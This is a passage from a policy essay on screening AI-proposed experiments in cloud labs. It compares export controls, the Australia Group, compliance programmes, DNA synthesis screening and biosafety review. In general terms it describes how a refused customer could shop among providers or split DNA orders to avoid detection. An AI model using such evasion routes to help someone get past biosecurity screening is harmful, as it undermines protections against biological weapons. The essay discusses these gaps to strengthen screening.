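The research institute RAND published a survey of cloud labs in April 2025. RAND's *Terrorism Risk Management* page says the survey covers 15 labs around the world and how they could help bad actors develop chemical or biological weapons. Brockmann and colleagues, citing the survey among other sources, write that the first cloud labs appeared in the United States and the United Kingdom, followed by China, Canada and Singapore.

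The number open to outside customers is probably much smaller. *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that most of RAND's fifteen are internal platforms of private organisations. It names three main commercial providers, Emerald Cloud Lab, Strateos and Ginkgo Bioworks, all American. Contracts with Emerald reportedly start above $250,000 a year. A new customer has to adapt a protocol to the provider's software and instruments with the help of the provider's staff, who would ask what the work was for.

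Because there are so few cloud labs, a customer refused by one has few others to try. The essay treats contract research organisations, where people do the experiments, as a greater concern, at least for specialised work that gains little from automation. A rule limited to cloud labs would therefore miss some of a refused customer's alternatives, even if every cloud lab followed it.

A simple calculation shows why the number of providers matters. Suppose each laboratory has a 90% chance of refusing a dangerous customer, independently of the others, and the customer applies to *n* of them. The chance that at least one accepts is

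1 − 0.9ⁿ

The chance of acceptance is 10% with one laboratory, about 27% with three, and about 79% with fifteen. These figures are too high because they assume independent decisions, whereas laboratories that look for the same warning signs would tend to refuse the same people. But if even one suitable laboratory does no screening, the chance of acceptance is 100%, however careful the others are.

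Uneven screening is already a problem for synthetic DNA. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that order screening has become central to biosecurity policy in places including the United States, the EU, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Many providers elsewhere, particularly in low- and middle-income countries, have no explicit duty to screen.

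Exporting states deal with a similar problem by sharing denial notifications, but these cover only refused export licences. A cloud lab that turns a customer away has refused a service, and licensing authorities may never hear of it. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* mentions proposals for a security consortium of cloud labs with customer screening, modelled on the DNA industry's self-regulation. Members could share refusals across borders without waiting for governments to agree on what counts as an export.

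Sharing refusals would also spread mistakes. If one laboratory wrongly suspected a new company, the company might lose access to every laboratory in the consortium. The shared record would need to include the reason for each refusal, and customers would need a way to contest it. Laboratories outside the consortium could still accept a customer that members had refused.

### The 2025 proposal for controls on cloud labs

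Dress (2025), in *US Commerce hears export control pitch on cloud labs amid AI-biotech fears*, reports that on 5 June 2025 a biology and security researcher told a Commerce Department advisory committee that export controls on cloud labs and robotics could help the United States stay ahead as AI and biotechnology converge. The researcher spoke amid growing fear that AI could be used to create biological weapons. The Bureau of Industry and Security's notice *Materials and Equipment Technical Advisory Committee* (2025) announces a partly closed meeting on the same day, probably the one where the researcher spoke. No control on cloud labs appears to have followed.

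Keeping a technological lead and preventing weapons would call for rather different rules. A government trying to keep its lead would restrict capable foreign competitors, even if their research was harmless. To prevent weapons, it would also have to consider American customers, whom export controls mostly leave alone.

Congress has considered building more cloud labs. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Cloud LAB Act* (2026) describes a bill that would direct the National Science Foundation to establish a national network of these labs, to give researchers better equipment and produce data for training AI models. Much of the work in such a network would involve no export.

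A recent rule on computer chips suggests how a control on laboratory robots might work. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), exporters have needed a licence since November 2026 for advanced chips they know are going to a data centre that sells more than a set amount of remote computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. The exporter must find out how the data centre checks its customers. If its operator can't or won't explain, the law presumes that the exporter knows about the restricted use.

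BIS could similarly make a foreign cloud lab check its customers as a condition of buying American robots. This is probably the best way to extend export control to remote experiments, because officials would act while the equipment was still in the United States and would not need to treat every remote session as an export.

The chip rule has advantages that a rule on robots would lack. Officials can set a limit on computing power, but there is no comparable measure of how hazardous a laboratory's experiments are. Basic laboratory robots are also easy to obtain. The essay on cloud labs mentions liquid-handling machines that cost about $16,000 and work with free software. Users still need biological skill and must solve hardware problems, but a foreign laboratory might manage without the American equipment the rule controlled. Even a successful rule would not affect an American customer's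 order from an American laboratory.

### A legitimate experiment that should not run

Suppose the detergent maker wants to test its enzyme as a dry powder. Its AI system proposes that the robots weigh out ninety-six portions on an open bench, because a cover would slow them down. Technicians who refill the machine and clear blockages several times a day would breathe in enzyme dust, which can cause allergies and asthma. Detergent makers learned this in the 1960s, when factory workers fell ill, and later enclosed their machinery and coated the enzyme granules.

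A licensing officer with complete information about the project would approve it. The enzyme is not on a control list, the company makes detergent, and the test suits that business. Nobody involved has a suspicious record, and there is no sign that anyone will divert the results to a weapons programme. An intelligence report or a visit to the company would confirm these facts and only make the officer more confident. A safety reviewer should still stop the experiment until the laboratory has enclosed the powder or found another way to protect its staff.

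The dust could also settle on another customer's samples and spoil the results. Contamination with living material can get worse over time, and *Safe-SDL* identifies containment and contamination as particular concerns in automated biology because some experimental systems replicate themselves. Export officials do consider whether a recipient can store a listed item securely, but they are mainly concerned with theft and diversion, so their review doesn't establish whether the recipient's ventilation works.

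Automated safety checks can miss the same danger if they were designed to catch a different one. The simulation described earlier could confirm that the robot arm will not hit anything and that no reagents will react, without modelling airborne dust. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) notes that software that keeps robots within modelled limits can't protect against hazards the model leaves out. It also warns that a monitoring system that misses a hazard does not make the equipment safe.

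Conversely, a step in a weapons project can pass every physical check. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* argues for separate controls on equipment safety and biosecurity because they prevent different harms, and notes that a physical interlock can't stop someone from releasing harmful information. The same people could do both reviews, but approval in one should not count as approval in the other.

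The two reviews also differ in who is at risk. Export officials mostly worry about what a foreign recipient will do later, while a laboratory accident first affects people in or near the laboratory. If the German detergent maker orders the powder test from Singapore, the people exposed to the dust are in Singapore. Singapore has the strongest reason to review the safety of the work and the legal power to stop it. Domestic safety rules, including institutional biosafety review, are a better model for screening for accident risk.

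### Resolution 1540

A defender of the export-control model could object that the wider system for preventing the spread of weapons also covers activity within a country. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires all states to have effective export controls and to prohibit non-state actors from developing, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also account for related materials, keep them secure and protect them physically.

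These duties do apply to the all-American arrangement. If someone used the Boston laboratory to develop a biological weapon, the prohibition would apply even without an export. It also covers development with ordinary, unlisted equipment. A state could reasonably present the screening of domestic experiments for misuse as part of carrying out the resolution.

But the resolution does not require states to screen experiments. A law against developing weapons lets the police act once they learn of a weapons project, but it doesn't require anyone to look for one in a laboratory's orders. The duty to secure related materials is more preventive, but the resolution defines those materials as ones covered by relevant treaties and arrangements or by national control lists. That definition may cover a dangerous toxin, but it generally won't cover the salts and routine measurements of a split programme.

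States also have considerable freedom to decide which measures are "appropriate" and "effective". The Dutch government still had no complete list of its pathogen sites eight years after the Council adopted the resolution. The resolution doesn't set general laboratory safety standards either. Locking up a pathogen may prevent some accidents as well as theft, but a state could meet all its duties under the resolution and still allow the detergent maker's robots to weigh enzyme powder on an open bench.

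## The charge that supplier regimes are discriminatory cartels

Singapore can give itself the legal power to review experiments in its laboratories, but foreign customers may still think it unfair that Singapore decides what they can study. Export control has faced this objection for about fifty years. Many developing countries see the supplier regimes as clubs in which wealthy exporters decide privately what others may buy. Their resentment has practical consequences, because a refusal stops a sale only if other possible suppliers also refuse.

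The charge has five parts:

- The members choose one another. China has led the recent criticism of regimes with "self-selected membership", as Brockmann describes them.
- They deliberate in secret. Brockmann reports that outsiders have perceived the Australia Group as "secret, exclusive, cartel-like".
- Their rules affect countries that had no say in them. In China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Working Paper on UNGA Resolution “Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses* (2024), China calls a role in governing export controls an inalienable right of all states.
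- The rules hold back peaceful research that arms-control treaties promise to support. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, has complained of this for many years, according to SIPRI (2024), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.
- The rules protect the suppliers' commercial lead. The Chinese paper argues that refused licences lock developing countries into the low end of the world economy.

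A cartel is a group of sellers that limits supply to raise its members' profits, so the word fits only the last part of the charge well. A regime that limits supply to prevent weapons programmes could be secretive and unfair without being a cartel.

### From India's nuclear test to the General Assembly

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Seven supplier countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. India had no part in it and for decades denounced such arrangements as discriminatory.

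Fifteen states founded the Australia Group in 1985, while negotiations on the Chemical Weapons Convention were still under way. Non-aligned states argued that Article XI of the convention, on economic and technical development, would rule out barriers to trade in chemicals. Iran became one of the Group's sharpest critics, although chemical attacks on Iranians had led to the Group's creation. When the Group added biological weapons to its work in 1991, the dispute spread to the Biological Weapons Convention, whose members were discussing how to verify compliance.

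The argument eased after the attacks of 11 September 2001, as more governments accepted export controls as a way to keep weapons from terrorists. In 2004 the Security Council made national controls compulsory through Resolution 1540.

China revived the dispute in 2021 with a General Assembly resolution on "peaceful uses" of technology. SIPRI counts 78 votes in favour that year and 94 for a second version in 2022. The third, the UN General Assembly's *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2024), passed by 105 votes to 53, with 24 abstentions. Brazil, which had just chaired both the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime, and Argentina, a member of all four regimes, had both abstained previously, but this time Brazil voted in favour and Argentina against.

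These resolutions are not legally binding. In the 2024 text, the UN General Assembly noted "undue and increasing restrictions" on exports to developing countries and objected to attempts to impose them through the regimes. It also said that nobody should abuse the right to peaceful uses for proliferation.

The First Committee, which handles disarmament and international security, adopted China's fourth resolution by a vote on 31 October 2026, Beijing time, according to Yicai's *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026). *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向* (万 and 曹, 2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that the full Assembly adopted it on 4 December. A foreign ministry spokesman said it had again passed by a large majority, but gave no count. He added that the gap between rich and poor countries was widening as AI and other new technologies advanced, and accused unnamed states of building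 a technological iron curtain.

These votes do not show what governments think of the Australia Group itself. Many governments and commentators think China's main aim is to discredit American controls on advanced chips. SIPRI finds that the other supporters had wider grievances, perhaps more about national export controls and sanctions than about the regimes. The votes do show that many governments will support a general complaint about technology restrictions, and a new system for screening experiments would probably attract the same complaint.

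### Who may join, and who has to follow

The Australia Group has 42 member states and the European Union. Since 2008 it has admitted only Mexico, in 2013, and India, in 2018.

A state applying to join first sends an expression of interest. If no member objects, the state submits an account of its export laws, which members can question before deciding. The published criteria include good standing in both weapons conventions, controls on every listed item, and penalties that the state is willing to enforce. Because members decide by consensus and may consider other factors, any one of them can block an applicant that meets every published criterion.

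An applicant must also make, export or transship controlled items. Brockmann thinks the purpose was to admit states that would have to apply the controls in practice. The rule excludes countries that only buy such items, although the controls affect buyers most directly.

Supporters of the regimes can cite India as proof that a critic can join. It entered the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2016, the Wassenaar Arrangement in 2017 and the Australia Group in 2018, without ever signing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But India is a large exporter with advanced industries, so its admission is weak evidence that a smaller country could get in. Nor did joining make India a firm defender of the regimes, since it abstained on the first three resolutions. China, the leading critic of exclusive regimes, belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and has used that group's consensus rule to keep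 India out.

Since 2014, states outside the Australia Group have also been able to declare that they will follow its guidelines and lists, an option called adherence. No one has to approve the declaration or check that the state complies. Kazakhstan made one in 2015 and was still the only adherent according to Brockmann's 2025 account, though Chile announced in 2022 that it intended to follow. The Missile Technology Control Regime has four adherents and the Nuclear Suppliers Group has six.

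An adherent to the Australia Group gets briefings, help with implementation and regular contact with the chair, but no vote and no automatic route to membership. Brockmann suggests that some governments see adherence as second-class status. Kazakhstan voted for all three earlier resolutions, so a state may apply the rules willingly and still object to how the regimes work.

Many countries use the Group's lists without ever having adhered. According to Brockmann, most states that introduced export controls after Resolution 1540 either consulted those lists when writing their own or adopted the EU's list, which includes them. The regimes' members cite the resolution in their defence.

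Resolution 1540 is a good answer to anyone who rejects export controls altogether, but China's working paper accepts that controls are necessary and that each state may decide on its own. The resolution is less help with the complaint about rule-making. It was adopted by the Security Council, which has fifteen members, and it does not say whose list a country should use. A Kenyan official who has to write a control list will naturally turn to one that experts elsewhere have already prepared, though she had no chance to discuss what went into it.

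The Non-Aligned Movement prefers agreements that all states negotiate and that apply equally to everyone. The General Assembly endorsed this in 2024, but it asked less of the existing regimes than it had in 2022. SIPRI points out that the Assembly wanted them "open to participation by all states" in 2022, while in 2024 it asked for them to be "transparent and inclusive, in line with their respective mandates". A regime could meet the 2024 request without admitting any new members.

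### What the Australia Group keeps secret

The Australia Group publishes its control lists, its guidelines and the factors it considers before it lists an item. A company in a non-member country can therefore find out what members control and get some idea of what they may add. But members keep their discussions about the lists and their information about refused licences confidential. Some of this secrecy is hard to avoid, because they share intelligence about buyers and commercial details about sellers.

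Other gaps have less to do with security. Brockmann notes that the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Nuclear Suppliers Group publish extensive advice on applying export controls, while the Australia Group offers little beyond a handbook to its lists. Its annual public statement is mostly standard wording. The Australia Group says it engages with about fifty non-members a year, but it has reported no regional dialogues since 2022 and has instead invited selected countries to sessions at its own meetings.

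A researcher who can't get equipment will probably care less about these meetings than about why their own order was blocked. The American rules on notice and appeal protect the applicant, which is normally the exporter. The university that ordered the incubators may learn only that its supplier can't deliver them.

### What the weapons treaties promise

The fourth part of the charge relies on a promise that Revill and Garzón Maceda (2022) describe in *Options for International Cooperation under Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention*. Under Article X, the convention's members undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses of biological agents, and each has a right to take part. They must also implement the convention in a way designed to avoid hampering one another's economic or technological development. Negotiators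 paid the article little attention in the early 1970s, but it has become steadily more divisive since.

The regimes' members defend them by citing the same treaties. Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention forbids states to help anyone acquire biological weapons, and Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention does the same for chemical weapons. SIPRI adds that the treaties recognise a right to take part in exchanges but do not oblige any state to transfer technology.

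These duties don't conflict on paper, because the promise covers sales for vaccine research and the ban covers sales for weapons programmes. But the same incubators could be going to either, and the convention has no procedure for determining which before they ship. In practice the supplier's government decides. The buyer's government may know that the laboratory makes vaccines, but it has no say in the decision. Much of the legal argument over Article X is about who should do the end-use analysis.

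Australia Group members also pledge not to impede trade or cooperation "that could not contribute" to chemical or biological weapons activities or terrorism. Taken literally, this protects very little trade, because a fermenter, for example, could always contribute to a weapons programme. A pledge covering trade that was unlikely to contribute would protect buyers more, but the supplier's government would still judge what was likely.

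Revill and Garzón Maceda point out that a state with a grievance about a refused export can already request consultation under Article V of the convention, which covers problems with carrying the convention out. They do not expect this to satisfy everybody. Richard Lennane, a former UN official who contributed to the same volume, thinks the problems with Article X are systemic rather than the result of individual decisions. He proposes a committee to study them and recommend remedies.

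### Do the suppliers profit?

A supplier regime would be an unusual cartel, because refusing a sale costs the supplier money. The Australia Group's no-undercut policy somewhat resembles a cartel agreement, because it gives a country that refuses a sale some protection against losing the business to another member. But no member earns a higher price as a result. The suppliers would gain only in the long run, if the refusal prevented the buyer from becoming a competitor.

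The best evidence that export controls are meant to secure a technological lead comes from national controls rather than supplier regimes. SIPRI notes that the United States has defended its controls on advanced chips and quantum computers as limits on China's military, but that American officials have also spoken of using export controls to stay ahead in important technologies. The United States imposed these controls alone or with a few allies. In biology, the 2025 proposal for American controls on cloud labs was also partly aimed at a technological lead. China has also proposed its own controls on AI models and drug-development technology.

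Export controls imposed for commercial advantage damage the regimes' reputation even when the regimes had nothing to do with them. A buyer usually can't tell whether a government refused a licence for security or for advantage, because the government will cite security either way. Brockmann expects the growing use of export controls as an economic weapon to make countries outside the regimes more sceptical of all of them.

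### How much harm to science?

The General Assembly's debates have produced little evidence on whether the controls harm research in developing countries. SIPRI observes that the 2024 discussion was mostly about the share of world trade controls affect and the number of licences governments refuse. Delay, cost and suppliers' own caution could do as much harm as refusals, and the evidence on each is different.

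The regimes' defenders emphasise how few applications governments refuse. China replies that most of the refused applications involve developing countries. Both could be right. For example, officials might receive 1,000 applications, 900 for buyers in rich countries and 100 for buyers in poorer ones. If they refused 5 from the first group and 15 from the second, the overall refusal rate would be 2%, but it would be 15% for the poorer countries and less than 1% for the rich ones.

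Even if China's claim is correct, it does not prove that officials discriminate when they decide. The United States allows listed biological equipment to be exported without a licence essentially only to Australia Group members. Nearly all applications therefore concern other countries, and so would nearly all refusals, even if officials treated every application alike. The unequal treatment comes earlier, in the rule about who has to apply. A Belgian laboratory can receive its fermenter without a licence while a Kenyan one waits for a decision, although nobody has yet looked at what either laboratory does.

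China's paper also cites a 2022 report by the UN Secretary-General, which collects the views of member states and, according to China, contains many specific examples of undue restrictions. Examples from aggrieved governments can show that a problem exists, but not how common it is or how often the refused item was meant for peaceful research.

Evidence on delay comes mainly from trade with China, and much of it from semiconductor companies, so little can be inferred from it about a university waiting for biological equipment. The harm from a given delay also varies widely. Two extra months may hardly matter for a new building but could ruin a project whose grant ends in the summer.

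End-use statements, legal advice and staff time cost money, which small laboratories probably find hardest to afford. Western governments answer with studies showing that countries that adopt export controls also trade more in advanced goods. Controls might increase trade by making a country a more trusted customer, but growing technology trade also gives a country more reason to adopt controls. National trade figures also can't show whether a particular laboratory went without a machine.

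The hardest harm to measure comes from suppliers' own caution. A company that finds the rules confusing may not offer a price to a buyer in an unfamiliar country. No one then files an application, so no refusal appears in the statistics. A supplier may also go further than the government demands, as Anthropic did when it disabled its models for everyone, but that case doesn't show how often sellers of laboratory equipment do something similar.

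SIPRI also cites recent analyses concluding that supplier restrictions are one of many obstacles to technology transfer and that sanctions often matter more than export controls. So a laboratory that can't buy a reagent abroad may have a problem with its bank or budget rather than with export licensing. Export controls probably do serious harm to particular projects, but the claim that they hold back science across the developing world remains unproven.

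### When a company is the screener

An AI company or cloud lab that screened experiments would write its own rules. A microbiologist in Nairobi would have even less influence over those rules than her government has over the Australia Group's lists, since Kenya can at least object and vote at the United Nations.

Governments have started to object to private control of AI as well. In November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a resolution drafted by Russia by 79 votes to 57. According to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, the resolution opposes the monopolisation of AI by a small group of countries and corporations, calls for wider access for developing countries, and excludes military uses. Sputnik gives 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance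 draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47 and attributes the result to the United Nations. The United States and the European Union objected to the draft.

The treaty argument would lose most of its legal force against a company, because Articles X and XI bind states, and a private laboratory breaks neither by turning away a customer. But a government that required the screening would have to consider whether the screening hampered other treaty members' peaceful research, particularly if it described the requirement as part of carrying out the Biological Weapons Convention.

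Some access rules already depend on nationality or ownership rather than a judgement about risk. The American restriction on Anthropic's models applied to foreign users regardless of their purpose. In September 2025 Anthropic itself announced that it would not serve organisations more than half owned by companies based in countries it does not support, such as China, wherever those organisations operate. These rules cover general-purpose AI models, but a company that screened experiments might well extend them to its scientific customers.

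A cloud lab would be more likely to rely on affiliation. It can check a well-known university in minutes, but a new institute in a country with few public records may take weeks. The lab might understandably refuse customers it can't verify, and truthfully report that it turns away very few people. As with export licences, a low overall refusal rate could hide a high one for honest researchers at unfamiliar institutions. Price, though, would stop many of these researchers before they submitted a proposal.

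A refused researcher would also have fewer protections than an American exporter, because a private laboratory ordinarily doesn't have to give a rejected customer an explanation or an appeal. If software made the decision, the laboratory's own staff might not know which part of the proposal led to the refusal, or whether it was based on something about the customer instead of the experiment.

Private screeners have a financial interest that licensing officials lack. A cloud lab loses a fee when it refuses an experiment, which gives it a reason to be too lenient. If it also does its own research, it has a reason to be too strict with competitors, and it sees their plans before anybody else does. Ginkgo, for example, is a biotechnology company that also runs a cloud lab. This dual role is not evidence that Ginkgo has misused a customer's proposal, but a customer with a rival product could reasonably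 want somebody else to decide whether its experiment was dangerous.

A single commercial laboratory that refuses a customer is not a cartel, since the customer can go to another. The charge would be more accurate if laboratories shared their refusals, because competitors would then have a common list of people they might not serve, and competition authorities tend to look closely at such arrangements. But sharing refusals would also make screening more effective, since it is one of the few ways to stop a dangerous customer from trying one laboratory after another.

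If a few governments screened AI-proposed experiments, they would face much the same complaints about membership and rule-making as the Australia Group. Countries with cloud labs would write the rules, and customers elsewhere would have to accept them. This arrangement is easiest to defend when the screening is meant to prevent accidents, because the people who would be exposed, for example to enzyme dust, work in the country that makes the decision. The victims of a weapon could live anywhere, so a government that screens for misuse can't claim to be protecting only its own residents.

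### What fairer rules would cost

Publishing the criteria would be the easiest improvement. The Australia Group publishes what it controls without revealing what its members know about particular buyers. A cloud lab could likewise publish which types of experiment need review, what proof of identity it accepts and how long a decision should take. Dishonest customers would also read this, so the lab would have good reason to keep secret its methods for recognising suspicious patterns.

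It could also publish how many proposals it refuses, by country and type of institution. Amanda Moodie, an American policy specialist who contributed to Revill and Garzón Maceda's volume, suggests something similar for export controls, with states including refused exports in their reports on Article X so that others could identify trends. If the categories were large enough, the figures would reveal little about individual cases. Others could use them to decide where to look for discrimination, though the figures alone would not prove it.

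An independent appeal would cost more, but a screen might need one. In the earlier base-rate example, nearly all the alarms raised without outside information were false. If a laboratory refused experiments because of such alarms, nearly everyone it refused would deserve to win an appeal.

The main security risk of appeals is that they could expose the evidence behind a refusal. A refusal may depend on a tip from an intelligence agency or another laboratory, and if appeals exposed such tips, the sources might stop providing them. The screen would then lose the outside information it most needs. A panel could instead read the evidence privately and give the customer a summary. This would protect the source, but the customer couldn't properly answer details they hadn't seen. The panel would also sometimes allow an experiment that the laboratory had been right to refuse. Delay would be a smaller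 security problem, since the experiment could stay on hold until the panel decided.

The critics most want a share in rule-making, but the regimes' record suggests that granting it could make control lists harder to update. Wassenaar members decide by consensus, and according to SIPRI, Russia has reportedly vetoed recent additions to their lists. The Australia Group, the only regime without Russia, agrees changes more consistently. Still, critics would not necessarily obstruct a regime from within. SIPRI found few signs that China's campaign at the United Nations had disrupted the Nuclear Suppliers Group, where China has continued to take part. Wider membership would also give more governments access to confidential information, possibly including governments whose own buyers were under suspicion.

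Those who screen experiments could separate writing the rules from reviewing individual cases. Scientists from countries without cloud labs could help decide which types of experiment need review, see the reasons for proposed changes and publish their objections, but they would have no veto. A smaller group would handle the customers' files and the tips, so the outside scientists would never see the most sensitive information. Each revision of the rules would take longer, however, and the scientists' countries would still have to trust the smaller group to apply the rules fairly to their researchers.

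## What can be kept from export control, and what experiment screening uses instead

Some parts of export control would work in a cloud lab with little change, while others depend on conditions that experiments do not meet. The table sorts six components accordingly. Its verdicts are inferences from the comparison so far, not findings taken from any single source.

| Component | Verdict | Reason |
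|---|---|---|
| Catch-all trigger | Change | A laboratory seldom knows the end use, so signs of risk must also start a review |
| End-use statement | Change | Research goals shift, so someone must keep comparing the statement with the work |
| Denial sharing | Change | A split programme may produce no refusals to share |
| Class licences | Change | Limits on materials do not reveal a change of purpose |
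| Internal compliance programmes | Use as they stand | The laboratory sees every order first and can decline to run it |
| Penalties | Use for deceit, drop for unforeseen results | Fines for surprises would discourage laboratories from reporting them |

The catch-all trigger needs the most rewriting. A screening rule can keep the government's notice, because an official with a tip about a customer could warn a cloud lab as officials now warn exporters. The part based on the exporter's own knowledge would rarely start a review, so the rule would need triggers that a laboratory can observe, such as experiments that no longer fit the stated goal. It would also have to apply even when nothing is exported.

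Export control's penalties for false statements carry over easily to experiment screening, since lying about an experiment is much like lying about an incubator order. Fines for unknowing violations, which American officials can also impose on exporters, carry over less well. If a laboratory were fined whenever an experiment had an unexpectedly dangerous result, its managers would have a reason not to report it.

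### Internal compliance programmes

An internal compliance programme is a company's own system for checking its exports. In 2019, the European Commission recommended seven elements for such a programme: commitment from senior managers, clear responsibilities and enough staff, training, a procedure for screening transactions, audits with corrective action, record-keeping, and physical and information security.

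A programme at the incubator manufacturer might work like this. When a clerk enters the order for twenty incubators, the sales software blocks shipment until the compliance office releases it. A compliance officer compares the incubators with the control list, looks up the buyer on the government's published lists and checks the order for the usual red flags. She notices that the university has no biology department and asks the trading company to explain. Depending on the answer, she releases the order, applies for a licence or turns the order down.

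An export compliance officer needs the authority to stop a shipment and should not report to the sales manager, who may earn a bonus on the order. The officer keeps records for at least five years, as both American and EU rules require. An auditor from outside the compliance office periodically checks a sample of completed orders to see whether staff followed the procedure. If the auditor finds a shipment that should have had a licence, the company can report it to the authorities and correct the procedure.

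The programme moves the first review from the state to the firm, because licensing officers never see most exports. The state still writes the rules, inspects records and punishes violations, so it can rely on firms without trusting them completely. It also gives firms reasons to do the review well. American officials may reduce the penalty for a violation if the exporter had an effective programme. The EU normally requires a programme from exporters who want a global authorisation, a single licence that covers many shipments.

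A cloud lab could set up much the same arrangement as a company that exports controlled equipment. It would appoint someone who can halt a run and does not answer to the sales department, write down which experiments need a specialist's approval, and train the people who load the machines to report anything odd. An auditor could place test orders to check whether the staff follow the rules.

A compliance programme would be less familiar to the companies likely to run cloud labs. Brockmann and colleagues find that established chemical and biological companies generally know their obligations well, but that newer entrants often have much weaker compliance structures, or none. Start-ups have few staff and may outgrow their original procedures. For digital service providers, it is also still unclear whether export controls apply to some of their business. A screening law could remove that uncertainty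 by stating what a laboratory's programme must contain.

Even with a good programme, the laboratory would not know what its customer does elsewhere. Brockmann and colleagues warn that limited screening might not deter a motivated actor who can hide their identity and intentions. The company also has the same conflict of interest as all private screeners, because it pays for the programme and earns money from the orders. The arrangement therefore needs the audits and the state's power to inspect.

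### DNA synthesis screening

Companies that make synthetic DNA already screen orders in a way that resembles experiment screening. A customer sends a genetic sequence as a string of letters, and the company makes and ships the molecule. According to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, the company usually compares the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks whether the customer looks suspicious, and then fills, delays or refuses the order.

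A vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus, so when an order matches the database, someone has to find out who the customer is, where they work and what they want the DNA for. This is end-use analysis, but the sequence check has already reduced the number of orders that need it.

Experiments are harder to sort in this way, because the routine steps of a split programme do not resemble anything known to be dangerous. Even DNA screening software needs regular updates. HHS (2023), the US health department's guidance to providers, recommends extending screening beyond regulated organisms and toxins to all sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, as the science allows. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes an October 2025 study in *Science* that found a gap in how the software handles proteins redesigned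 by AI. The researchers had not shown that the redesigned proteins would be dangerous, and screening companies released fixes before the study appeared.

In the United States, screening is becoming a condition of federal research funding. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces the practice from voluntary government guidance in 2010 to a funding requirement under the Biden administration. An executive order withdrew that requirement in 2025, and the White House issued a replacement on 5 November 2026.

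The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the new rules in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. Anyone who receives federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order above a minimum length with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check who their customers are, report flagged orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years. The rules also cover benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. A new machine must not run any job that a verified screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified.

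A researcher who violates the policy can lose their federal funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against their whole institution. But the policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, so a company like the detergent maker could buy from an uncertified supplier. NTI wants Congress to combine two pending bills into a law that covers every supplier.

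王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports that the US government will introduce its new rules on synthetic DNA in stages over 340 days, ending in October 2027. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but is unsure whether NIST will get the money for its new work. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that laboratories can also alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch.

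In the summer of 2026, Britain had only guidance for suppliers, published in 2024. The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* described ministers' plans, which included the option of amending existing law to require suppliers to establish that customers were legitimate and report warning signs. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that includes screening duties for suppliers. Such a proposal binds nobody until the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt it.

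Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American requirements could spread screening abroad because foreign suppliers want to sell in the American market. This incentive matters because, according to ChinaTalk, about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set targets for 2030 that more than 80% of providers screen both orders and customers, and that 90% correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

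In the report by 王, Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology objects that orders divided among providers remain difficult to recognise under the new American policy. The policy requires screeners to report flagged orders to federal authorities, which gives those authorities a view across suppliers. But they receive no report of a divided order if no supplier finds anything wrong with its part.

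Researchers have made some progress on the easier case, in which all the pieces are in one order. Tin Tức's *Israel phát triển công cụ ngăn việc lợi dụng ADN tổng hợp* reports on an algorithm from Ben-Gurion University in Israel, published in *Nature Communications*, that estimates how difficult it would be to join all the pieces in an order into the sequence of a known toxin. On the researchers' own test data, it detected every disguised sequence with no false alarms, but real orders are more varied than a test set. To use the algorithm on orders from several suppliers, somebody would first have to combine those orders.

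### Biosafety committees and dual-use review

Universities also review experiments before anyone runs them. In the United States, an institution that receives federal health funding for genetic engineering research needs a biosafety committee with at least five members, including two from outside the institution. The researcher describes the organisms, the planned genetic changes and the containment measures, and the committee can approve the work, ask for revisions or refuse. Riskier experiments need approval first, while some low-risk ones can begin as soon as the researcher registers them. Many committees meet about once a month, so a full review generally takes weeks.

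These committees mainly consider accidents. Dual-use research review asks a different question, which is how much harm the results or materials could do if the experiment succeeds. The American policy now in force is the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July. It replaced the 2024 policy on dual-use research and prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. This means work on a biological agent that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making the agent easier to transmit, and that could seriously harm society. Research that could potentially have such an outcome may still get funding after a review:

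1. The researcher decides whether the project might meet the definition and signs a statement to that effect.
2. If it might, a review group of at least five experts at the institution works with the researcher on an initial analysis of risks and benefits.
3. If a federal agency is considering the project for funding, the researcher and the group prepare a full assessment and a plan to prevent the dangerous outcomes.
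4. A single independent body, serving all the agencies, reviews these documents and makes a recommendation.
5. If the project gets funding, the institution's group checks at least once a year that the researcher is following the plan.

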